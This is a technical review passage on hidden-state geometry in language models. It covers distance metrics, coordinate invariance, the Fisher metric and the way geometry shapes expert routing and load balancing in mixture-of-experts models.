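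Both can be true of one model. Write each hidden state as x = m + p + a, where m is the mean over all prompts, p is what the tokens of one prompt have in common beyond that, and a is particular to the token. Let M, P and A be the average squared lengths of these parts. If the parts are unrelated and the hidden states are about equally long, the average cosines are

within a prompt: (M + P) / (M + P + A)

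between prompts: M / (M + P + A)

With M = 20, P = 5 and A = 75, the averages are 0.25 and 0.20. If P grows to 30 in a later layer and A shrinks to 50, the first average rises to 0.50 and the second stays at 0.20.

Schulte and Rügamer expect a rise within prompts because the model updates a prompt's tokens together and the same tokens influence them all. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that shuffling a prompt's tokens raised the average cosine further. Schulte and Rügamer's reasoning doesn't explain this, because a shuffled prompt contains the same tokens and the model still updates them together. More likely, the model can't predict shuffled text, so it makes default predictions, which come with similar hidden states. In that case M would grow, and the hidden states of the last tokens in different shuffled prompts should also become more alike.

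The attention sink adds very little to these averages. *OrthoRank* (2025) found in five Llama models that tokens become more similar to the first token with depth, while their similarity to the token at position 50 shows no consistent trend. If every later token has a cosine of 0.2 with the first token and the tokens are otherwise unrelated, any two later tokens have a cosine of only 0.04 with each other. In a prompt of 1,024 tokens, only one pair in 512 includes the first token.

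### Different distances, same predictions

There is a deeper problem with any distance between hidden states. Suppose the model computes its scores as Wh, where h is the vector that enters the unembedding W. Replace h by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W by WA⁻¹. The scores are the same as before:

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

For example, suppose a model's hidden states have two coordinates and its vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no". The rows of W are (2, 1) for "yes" and (1, 3) for "no". If A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the rows of WA⁻¹ are (2, 0.1) and (1, 0.3).

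| State | Original vector | New vector | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | 3 | 4 |
| y | (1, −1) | (1, −10) | 1 | −2 |
| z | (4, 1) | (4, 10) | 9 | 7 |

Originally, x is 2 units from y and 3 from z. After the change, it is 20 units from y and still 3 from z, so its nearest neighbour changes from y to z. The cosine between x and y falls from 0 to −0.98, but all predictions stay the same.

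Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did the same to small image networks. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each state's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and found an average overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with s neighbours in common have an overlap of s / (20 − s), so 0.72 means about 8.4 in common, or 16 percent replaced. Cain reads the overlap as a change in 28 percent of neighbours, which is too high. A more extreme matrix could replace more neighbours.

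### What normalisation rules out

Cain concludes that hidden states are defined only up to an invertible linear map. That is true where a linear layer reads the vector directly, but most language models apply a normalisation layer first.

Suppose we replace h by Ah throughout the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, and adjust all the weights that write to the stream or read from it. RMSNorm now divides Ah by the root mean square of Ah. The next weights can undo A, but they are the same for every token, so they can't correct a divisor that changes by a different factor for each token. In the example, the length of x grows 7.1-fold and that of z only 2.6-fold. A is therefore permitted only if it multiplies every length by the same factor, which leaves rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. (This ignores the tiny constant in the denominator. The learned gains are no obstacle, because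 the next weight matrix can absorb them.)

These changes preserve all cosines and all ratios between distances, so the average cosine, effective rank and nearest neighbours in Llama's residual stream are the same in all these equivalent versions of the model. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* makes a similar argument about learned embeddings. Earlier work had shown that rescaling individual coordinates can make the cosines between embeddings arbitrary, and the paper proves that restricting the vectors to unit length removes this freedom.

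But rotations don't preserve individual coordinates. In the earlier example based on Llama 2 7B, the first token had a length of about 2,970, nearly all of it in two coordinates. A rotation could spread that length evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, at about 46 each. The rotated model would compute the same function, and the token would still be about as long relative to the others, but none of its coordinates would exceed 100, the threshold for a massive activation. Rogue dimensions and the standardisation of coordinates also depend on the choice of axes.

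In models that use LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, adding the same number to every coordinate of a hidden state also leaves the predictions unchanged, because LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate. But it can change the cosines between hidden states. For example, if the hidden states have 768 coordinates with mean zero and variance 1, adding 1 to every coordinate raises their average cosine from 0 to 0.5. Llama and Mistral use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average, so the same shift would change their predictions. A shift like this might contribute to the average cosine of 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Subtracting the average coordinate from each hidden state and recomputing the cosine would show whether it does.

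The permitted changes also depend on where in the model one takes the vector. After the final normalisation layer, one can stretch single coordinates, as in the example, by multiplying a gain by 10 and dividing the matching column of W by 10. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that attention heads allow even more freedom. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. Rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Because the dot product of an average query and an average key stays fixed under these changes, the sign of the cosine between them is a fact about what the head computes, but its size is not.

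Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that varies between sets of weights that compute the same function is a property of the weights, not of the function. So if two models make identical predictions but have different average cosines, the need to predict text can't by itself explain either cosine. Something else about the training, such as the optimiser or the initial weights, must have determined which average cosine each model has.

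Once a model is trained, its weights are fixed, so they can't compensate for a change of coordinates in the hidden states. A few changes to the hidden states still don't affect the output. For example, multiplying a token's hidden state by a positive number just before the final RMSNorm leaves its prediction unchanged. Euclidean distances between last-layer states therefore include differences in length that the RMSNorm removes. In the middle layers, rescaling a state does matter, because later updates change the direction of a longer state less.

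### The causal inner product

One way around the problem is to use the model's weights to compute distances, so that a change of coordinates cancels out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) does this with the unembedding vectors. Its causal inner product is defined so that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", have perpendicular directions.

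To find a formula, they assume that learning one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary reveals little about the other's. For example, knowing that a word is French hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let C be the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary, and let u and v be differences between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". The inner product they use is

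⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

If a change of coordinates multiplies all output vectors by a matrix B, then C becomes BCBᵀ, and B cancels. The matching squared distance between two final hidden states h and h′ is

(h − h′)ᵀ C (h − h′)

This is the variance, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the difference between the scores that h and h′ produce. In the example, the scores for x and y differ by 2 and 6, so the variance is 4 and the distance, its square root, is 2. The scores for x and z differ by −6 and −3, which gives a distance of 1.5. By this measure, z is closer to x than y is, in both versions of the model.

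*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extended this approach to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also builds on it.

But requiring concepts to be perpendicular doesn't determine a unique inner product. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and the requirement fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. That leaves d free numbers, which is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these and take the simplest option.

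The perpendicular directions are also weak evidence that the formula captures meaning, since Golechha and colleagues obtained similar results from random data. C⁻¹ makes such results more likely because it evens out the spread of the output vectors.

The covariance also counts every token equally, so a token the model almost never predicts affects distances as much as "the" does. Since the formula uses only the unembedding, it defines distances between final hidden states but not between those in earlier layers.

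### The Fisher metric pulled back from the output

A different proposal covers every layer and weights tokens by how likely they are. It measures a small change in a hidden state by how much it changes the model's prediction. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the hidden state, computed through all the remaining layers, and let p be the list of predicted probabilities. The pulled-back Fisher metric is

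K = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The squared length of a small change δ is δᵀKδ, and half of that approximates the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the change.

δᵀKδ is the variance of the changes in the scores, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. At the final hidden state, the formula based on C is the same except that it weights all tokens equally. If later weights undo a change of coordinates, the changes in δ and J cancel, so δᵀKδ stays the same.

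In the two-token model, moving x by (0.2, 0.1) raises both scores by 0.5. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the step has length zero in the Fisher metric. A step of (0.1, −0.2) has the same Euclidean length, but it leaves the score for "yes" unchanged and lowers the score for "no" by 0.5. At x, where "yes" has a probability of 0.27, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after this step is about 0.025. At a state where "yes" already has a probability of 0.999, the same step would give a divergence about 200 times smaller.

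Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, tested this metric on several language models. When they changed hidden states slightly, K predicted the KL divergence from the model's original prediction well, as long as the changes were large enough to measure. K was much worse at predicting the change in the loss on the actual next token. This is expected because that loss usually has a slope at the current hidden state, and over short distances the slope matters more than the curvature that K describes.

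They then compared directions in which K is large, which they call observable, with the remaining directions, which barely affect the prediction. At almost every layer, changes along observable directions altered the prediction by orders of magnitude more than changes of the same length along the other directions. The gap usually widened towards the output. The effective number of observable directions grew gradually with depth but stayed far below the number of coordinates in the hidden state.

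The gap is weak support for the metric, because K is built to separate directions with large effects from those with small ones. The test mainly shows that the separation persists for changes of the size tested. The small number of observable directions is more informative. Unlike the intrinsic dimension and centred entropy of last tokens, this number does not rise and then fall across layers. Those measures describe where hidden states lie, while K describes which changes the remaining layers respond to. Hidden states can vary a lot in directions that a task doesn't need. For example, Pythia and OLMo-2 answered science questions just as well without the 50 directions of greatest variance in their last layer.

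Mudarisov and colleagues compute the metric for the prediction at a single position, which is a serious limit because the metric then ignores information that affects only later tokens. In the belief-state example, a direction that distinguishes only the contexts "01" and "10" would count as null, even though the difference matters for the token after next. Adding up K over several later positions would help, but it would take more compute.

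The metric is also local, so finding the distance between the hidden states of two prompts requires adding up small steps along a path between them. Most of that path may pass through states the model never produces. When predictions are nearly certain, K is close to zero in almost every direction, so large differences in meaning can appear as tiny distances.

### Are the hidden states arranged like a tree?

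Distances can also be used to look for hierarchy. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether the tokens of a prompt are arranged like points on a tree, where the distance between two points is the length of the path along the branches. Four points a, b, c and d form two pairs in three ways, which gives three sums of distances:

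ab + cd,  ac + bd,  ad + bc

On a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Half the difference between them, which Yang and colleagues call δ, therefore measures how far the points are from fitting on a tree. They divide δ by the largest distance in the set so that the scale of the hidden states doesn't affect the result.

They computed 818,904 of these scores for ten models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the median score was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the middle layers are far from tree-like and that the final layers are more tree-like.

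These scores are impossible under the formula in the paper. By the triangle inequality, the largest of the three sums is at most the total of the other two, so the second largest is at least half of the largest. The largest sum consists of two distances, so the difference between the top two sums is at most one diameter, and the score can't exceed 0.5. For Euclidean distances, the limit is about 0.29, which is the score for the corners of a square. If the paper left out a factor of two, the Euclidean limit would still be about 0.59.

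The middle layers also have high scores where the formula should give low ones. Qwen2.5-7B has massive activations from about layer 4. If the first token has length 1,000 and all the others have length 1, the others are at most 2 apart. δ is then at most 2 and the largest distance is at least 999, so the score is at most about 0.002. That is almost a perfect tree, because a tight cluster and one distant point are shaped like a tree with one long branch. The calculation probably differs from the published formula, and the pattern across layers can't be used as evidence until someone finds out how.

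Yang and colleagues checked one comparison with several distances, which few studies do. On code that the models generated for 50 programming problems, the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the base version by 0.25 with Euclidean distance, 0.36 with cosine distance and 0.31 after rescaling every state to the same length. They reported a difference of 0.29 with centred Euclidean distance. Centring alone can't change Euclidean distances, so this figure should also be 0.25 unless the sampling differed or the calculation included another step.

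### What would make one metric better than another

Independence from the choice of coordinates is useful, but it isn't enough. Mahalanobis distance also has it. This measure replaces C in the formula for hidden states with the inverse of the hidden states' own covariance matrix Σ:

(h − h′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − h′)

Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse of the hidden states' covariance matrix Σ, stays the same when an invertible matrix A maps each state h to Ah, because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and A cancels. It equals Euclidean distance after whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that their variance is equal in all directions. This gives a direction that the model ignores as much weight as one that determines its prediction. Directions with little variance are also hard to estimate from a limited sample.

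*Meaning Contracts* (2026) therefore uses only the 128 or 256 directions with the most variance. This makes the estimate more reliable, but it also makes it depend on the coordinates again, because stretching a coordinate can change which directions those are. This hardly matters in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, since normalisation already rules out such stretching.

A better way to choose a metric is to compare each one with something measured independently. *Meaning Contracts* uses sentences whose order of similarity is known in advance, such as chains that refine a meaning in five steps. It counts the layers in which cosine, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance each recover that order.

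*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compared the distances between hidden states with the differences between the predictions they led to, in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. For occurrences of the same token, Euclidean and angular distances matched the differences in prediction better in deeper layers. For different tokens, the correlation was negative and rose only towards zero in the late layers. So neither distance is a good general guide to how differently a model will continue two texts.

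The best metric can differ between these criteria. A metric that matches predictions should put "The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is in" close together, because they may lead to the same prediction despite their different meanings. A metric that matches meaning should put two paraphrases close together, even if they need different next words. The Fisher metric is better justified for compressing a model without changing its output. Centred cosine may work better for finding texts on the same topic, even though it doesn't account for what later layers do.

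A third criterion is the model's behaviour on word tasks. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) gave eight instruction-tuned models tasks with 5,000 nouns and compared the word similarities in their answers with those in their hidden states. Forced choices between words matched the hidden states much better than free associations did. The match was best in the early to middle layers for hidden states taken from prompts about a word's meaning, and in later layers for hidden states averaged over many natural contexts of a word.

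Researchers can also study this geometry without choosing a distance between individual states. *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) proposes a statistic that measures how representations change along a path of inputs and stays the same under changes of coordinates. The motivation is that two networks can look nearly identical under measures such as CKA and still respond very differently when their inputs change.

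## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a token's hidden state also determines which weights process the token. Texts on different subjects tend to use different experts, a pattern called expert specialisation. Wang and colleagues argue that the geometry of hidden states produces this specialisation. They call that geometry an open question, and conclude that understanding specialisation is "at least as hard" as understanding hidden states.

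### A bound on differences between scores

If h is a token's normalised hidden state and P is the router's matrix, with one row for each of the E experts, the scores are

g = P h

The router sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. OLMoE, an open model, uses 8 of 64 experts in each layer. A softmax or similar function turns the scores into weights, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs to the residual stream.

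Because P is linear, the scores of two tokens differ by P(h − h′). If ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch any vector, then

|Ph − Ph′| ≤ ‖P‖ |h − h′|

Two nearly identical hidden states must therefore get nearly identical scores, but states that are far apart can also get the same scores. Suppose two experts have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The states (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) are 10 units apart, but both get the scores 1 and 0 because both rows have a zero in the third coordinate.

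In real routers, most directions likewise have no effect on which experts a token gets. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that adding the same number to every score changes no choice, so with E experts, at most E − 1 directions matter. With 32 experts and 2,048 coordinates, at least 2,017 directions have no effect.

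Wang and colleagues refine the bound by separating the r directions in which hidden states are largest from the rest. If Π projects a vector onto those r directions,

|Ph − Ph′| ≤ ‖PΠ‖ |Π(h − h′)| + |P(I − Π)(h − h′)|

The last term is small when hidden states lie mostly along the main directions. But in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the refined bound was only slightly tighter than the simple one, and the actual differences between scores were far below both.

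They compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web passages at the middle layer of five pretrained models. Close pairs had similar scores, while distant pairs had either similar or different ones, so the plotted points formed a triangle. Likewise, whole texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and some models also used similar experts for dissimilar texts. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that similar hidden states are necessary, as well as sufficient, to explain similar expert use.

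"Sufficient" needs a condition, because a small change in the scores can change which experts are in the top k. Labzin and colleagues prove that the chosen experts stay the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out. If those two scores are 1.51 and 1.49, changing each by slightly more than 0.01 can swap the experts. Wang and colleagues found signs of this sensitivity when they kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions. The top expert mostly stayed the same, but more than 40 percent of tokens got a different sixth expert. Some of these changes may only reorder the chosen experts, but directions that contribute almost nothing to the bound can still affect the choice.

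### Load balancing and the shared direction

A shared direction can make every token prefer the same experts. Splitting h into the mean hidden state m and the token's own part a, as in the shared-mean formula, gives the scores Pm + Pa. The first part gives each expert the same offset for every token. Take three experts and three tokens, each with a different favourite:

| Token | Scores from a | With offsets (2, 0, 0) | With offsets (2, 2, 2) |
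|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0): expert 1 | (3, 2, 2): expert 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0): expert 1 | (2, 3, 2): expert 2 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1): expert 1 | (2, 2, 3): expert 3 |

Unequal offsets send all three tokens to expert 1. Equal offsets cancel in the softmax, so token A's highest-scoring expert gets a weight of 0.58 with or without them.

Many developers discourage uneven use with a load-balancing loss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues, in *Demons in the Detail*, give its usual form as E Σ fᵢpᵢ, where fᵢ is how often the router selects expert i and pᵢ is that expert's average weight. Wang and colleagues analyse a simpler loss, the squared distance between the average softmax weights and an even 1/E for each expert. For small scores, the softmax weight of expert i is approximately

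1/E + (gᵢ − average score) / E

Averaging over tokens removes the contribution of a. The loss therefore depends only on the offsets from m and is lowest when they are all equal. In the example, the average weights are about 0.75, 0.13 and 0.13 with unequal offsets, and exactly 1/3 each with equal offsets.

Real models are also trained to predict text, so Wang and colleagues expect the router to ignore the shared direction only partly. They found this in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss. Its tokens' hidden states became more alike with depth, but their router scores did not after layer 11, and the router responded less to the shared direction than to the next two directions.

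A controlled experiment supports this account. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained small models with and without a load-balancing loss. In the first mixture-of-experts layer, the loss reduced the differences between experts' average scores in every run. It had no consistent effect on the cosine similarity of the hidden states, so it changed how the router responded to them.

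Wang and colleagues also suggest why computing the loss on small batches destroys specialisation, as Qiu and colleagues had found earlier. If a small batch contains only Python code, whatever is common to code is part of the batch's shared direction, so the loss discourages sending code to particular experts. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Other models instead balance their experts by giving each one a bias, which the model adds to the expert's score only when choosing experts. After every training step, the bias is lowered for busy experts and raised for idle ones. In the example, biases of (−2, 0, 0) would restore balance without any change to the router. This may be why Wang and colleagues found no suppression of the shared direction in Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, which use such biases.

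### AdamW and Muon

gpt-oss-20b trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Trinity-Mini with Muon, which makes the singular values of each weight matrix's update nearly equal, so that no few directions dominate it. In Trinity-Mini, the tokens of a text did not become more similar with depth.

The two models also differ in how they balance experts, among other things, so Muon may not explain the contrast between them. Normalisation may matter too. Among the dense models that Wang and colleagues examined, token similarity rose with depth in all but Gemma 3, which normalises the output of each block as well as its input.

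DeepSeek-V2-Lite (AdamW) and Moonlight (Muon) are a closer match because they have almost the same architecture. Moonlight had higher token similarity in the first 20 of 26 layers and lower similarity only in the last three. But Hernanz points out that the models also differ in their balancing method, router scoring function, tokeniser and training data.

Hernanz removed these differences by training models that began with the same weights and processed the same batches. The smaller ones used 55 million parameters per token and chose 4 of 32 experts. These are averages over three seeds for the first mixture-of-experts layer, where the load is that of the busiest expert soon after the learning-rate warm-up, as a multiple of its fair share:

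| Optimiser | Average cosine of router inputs | Load of the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.07 | 1.14 |
| Muon | 0.41 | 4.06 |
| Muon, half the learning rate | 0.40 | 1.73 |

Muon therefore strengthened the shared direction in this layer. The biases took hundreds of steps to compensate, because each moves by only 0.001 per step. To test whether the shared direction caused the overload, Hernanz repeated the first 3,000 steps with Muon and subtracted the mean from this router's input. The busiest expert's load fell to between 1.11 and 1.16 times its fair share, while the model's loss changed by at most 0.0012.

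That is strong evidence that the shared direction causes the overload, at least in small models. The last row of the table shows that it isn't the only factor. At half the learning rate, the shared direction was just as strong, but the router's rows differed less along it, so the experts' offsets were more equal.

### Balance before training

The geometry of hidden states can cause a router to use experts unevenly even before training. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick study routers with random weights in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*. Such a router spreads tokens over the experts when the hidden states are diverse, but gives all tokens nearly the same scores when the hidden states have collapsed onto one direction.

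If the router is random and the hidden states have about the same length, the average cosine between states is roughly the share of the variation in router scores that all tokens have in common. The cosine within one text reached 0.98 in the earlier toy example of rank collapse, so nearly all tokens would choose the same experts. Scaling down what each layer adds prevented that collapse, and Wang and colleagues argue that scaling by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, also improves the balance across experts at the start of training.

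They also report that Muon keeps the experts better balanced as training goes on. This mostly agrees with Hernanz's results, although the two seem to conflict. According to Hernanz, the earlier experiments used one 500-million-parameter model, a single seed and no balancing method. In those experiments, expert use was more even with Muon than with AdamW, except in the first layer of the runs without depth scaling, where both were about equally uneven. When Hernanz trained without biases, expert use was also more even on average with Muon, but less even in the first mixture-of-experts layer.

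### The same question, different experts

If experts specialised by subject, two solutions to the same maths problem should use mostly the same experts. Wang and colleagues took 30 questions from the 2025 HMMT maths competition, with solutions written by 60 models, and ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the work. To compare two solutions, they divided the number of experts found in both sets by the total number of distinct experts across the two.

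Different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60 percent. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated solutions to the same question.

The 60 percent figure means little by itself. If a text used all experts almost equally, its set would contain about 80 percent of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67 percent. But comparing the three cases suggests that who wrote a solution affects expert use at least as much as which problem it solves. This is consistent with the bound, because differently worded solutions have different hidden states.

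In its first layer, gpt-oss-20b routed the word "apple" to largely the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a programming context, but in later layers it did not. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports an overlap of only 14 percent in the first two routing steps for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". These are single examples, but they show that the choice of experts depends on context as well as on the token.

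### Unrelated prompts, identical experts

The deep layers of gpt-oss-20b show the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues gave the model a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. The deep layers used nearly the same experts for both prompts while the model processed them. Expert use diverged once the model began to answer the exam question.

Researchers tested whether the unused experts mattered by keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by how often the model used them on a single hand-written paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts from four topics, but substantially when the text also included an answer.

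gpt-oss-20b begins its answers with the same marker and nearly the same words, such as "We need to", whatever the question. The experts overlapped less without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turn from the model's. ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable collapse. These results suggest that late hidden states represent the output the model is about to produce, as the last of the four proposed stages of inference would imply.

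Another possible cause is that chat training usually computes the loss only on answers. Training would then put little pressure on late layers to keep prompt tokens distinct, and the chat template would mark which tokens belong to the prompt. Fine-tuning one base model with and without a loss on prompts would distinguish between the two explanations.

Other models also routed unrelated texts to increasingly similar experts as each input was repeated, up to 12 times. This fits the geometric account, because repetition strengthens the shared direction.

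### Experts with a recognisable role

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic about understanding experts. They compared neurons, the intermediate values inside a feed-forward block, in 12 dense and mixture-of-experts models. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or LaTeX commands, they trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons.

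In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often almost enough, while dense models usually needed more. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts per token. OLMoE also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token, so the number of active parameters can't explain the gap.

But the comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while a dense model has one block per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 90 percent of those tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that always answered yes would score 0.95 on F1, their measure of accuracy, without using any neuron. Unless they rebalanced the examples after filtering, part of the advantage may come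 from the router's sorting rather than from simpler neurons.

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts in which each contributed most to the residual stream. A second model then had to identify which new examples fitted each description, and most of its F1 scores were above 0.8. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects or single tokens. That could explain why two solutions to the same problem use different experts, since their wording and formatting involve different tasks.

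But the descriptions cover only an expert's strongest contributions. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert processes one token in eight, far more than a narrow task like closing LaTeX brackets could account for. This rate also weakens one of the paper's controls. On prompts written for other experts, the described expert was inactive 80 percent of the time, but a randomly chosen expert would be inactive 87.5 percent of the time. Better evidence for the descriptions is that experts were usually active on the prompts written for them and often contributed most to the expected word.

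*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) finds individual experts hard to interpret and proposes studying the sequence of experts a token passes through. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same top expert in each of layers 8 to 16 often had similar meanings, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through these layers, so any two tokens that share one must be very similar in the information the routers use. It is more surprising that these tokens can be different words with similar meanings.

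*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also finds paths that mostly handle punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech, including in models with ordinary routing.

### Routers learn alongside their experts

Specialisation may also depend on how routers and experts train together. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that when a token with hidden state x goes to expert i, the gradients have the form

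router row of expert i: γ x

each input row of expert i: δ x

where γ and δ are single numbers. Both sets of weights therefore accumulate the hidden states of the same tokens. In three pretrained models, a higher router score went with a stronger response inside the chosen expert, as this predicts.

A load-balancing loss weakens the match because it pushes every router row along the hidden state of every token, including tokens routed to other experts. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with this loss and one that used biases to balance the load. The average cosine between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 in the first and 0.13 to 0.32 in the second. The greater similarity is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues, since equal offsets need not be zero. The first model also had a second loss that limits the size of the scores, so balancing isn't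 the only difference between the two.

To find out how much a router learns beyond this accumulation, they replaced it with a running average of the hidden states that each expert had received. Each token went to the experts whose averages had the highest bias-adjusted cosine similarity with its own hidden state. Perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40. Much of routing therefore consists of grouping similar hidden states, as Wang and colleagues claim. But the groups form together with the experts, so specialisation isn't purely a property of hidden states that exist independently of routing.

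### Does the difficulty follow from the bound?

Someone who knows the hidden states and the router can work out the scores, so routing is no harder to explain than those two things together. This bound doesn't show that specialisation is at least as hard to explain as hidden states. For that, a full explanation of routing would also have to explain the hidden states, which it can't do at a single layer, where 32 experts leave more than 2,000 directions unaccounted for.

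Wang and colleagues add that routing may be even harder to explain because different hidden states can use similar experts. This makes it harder to infer a hidden state from the experts it uses, but no harder to explain the choice of experts from the hidden state. Some routing doesn't depend on the geometry of hidden states. Hernanz notes that the first three mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4 choose experts by a fixed function of the token's number in the vocabulary.

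A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. Explaining why an expert handles legal text requires explaining why legal text differs from other text along the directions the router uses. Those directions change from layer to layer. In six models, Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into the part the router uses and the part it ignores. The first part predicted the top expert in the next layer about 35 percent of the time, and the second part did so 65 to 75 percent of the time. Following a token through the whole model therefore requires more than the few directions the router uses at one layer.

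The part of the hidden state that routers use may still be simpler than the whole. In four models, Labzin and colleagues rotated this part from each layer into a common set of coordinates. A single linear rule for predicting this part in one layer from the layer before then had an R² of 0.39 to 0.71, which was 79 to 90 percent of the R² that separate rules for each layer achieved.

The best reason to think that mixture-of-experts models add their own difficulty is an unexplained result from Hernanz. Training everything before the first router with Muon, apart from the token embeddings, did not produce the strong shared direction, and the average cosine stayed at 0.05. It rose to about 0.4 only when the experts were also trained with Muon, even though the first experts process a token after the router has chosen them. The experts can affect that router's input only through their gradients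 during training, so a full explanation of the hidden states in these models would have to include the experts.
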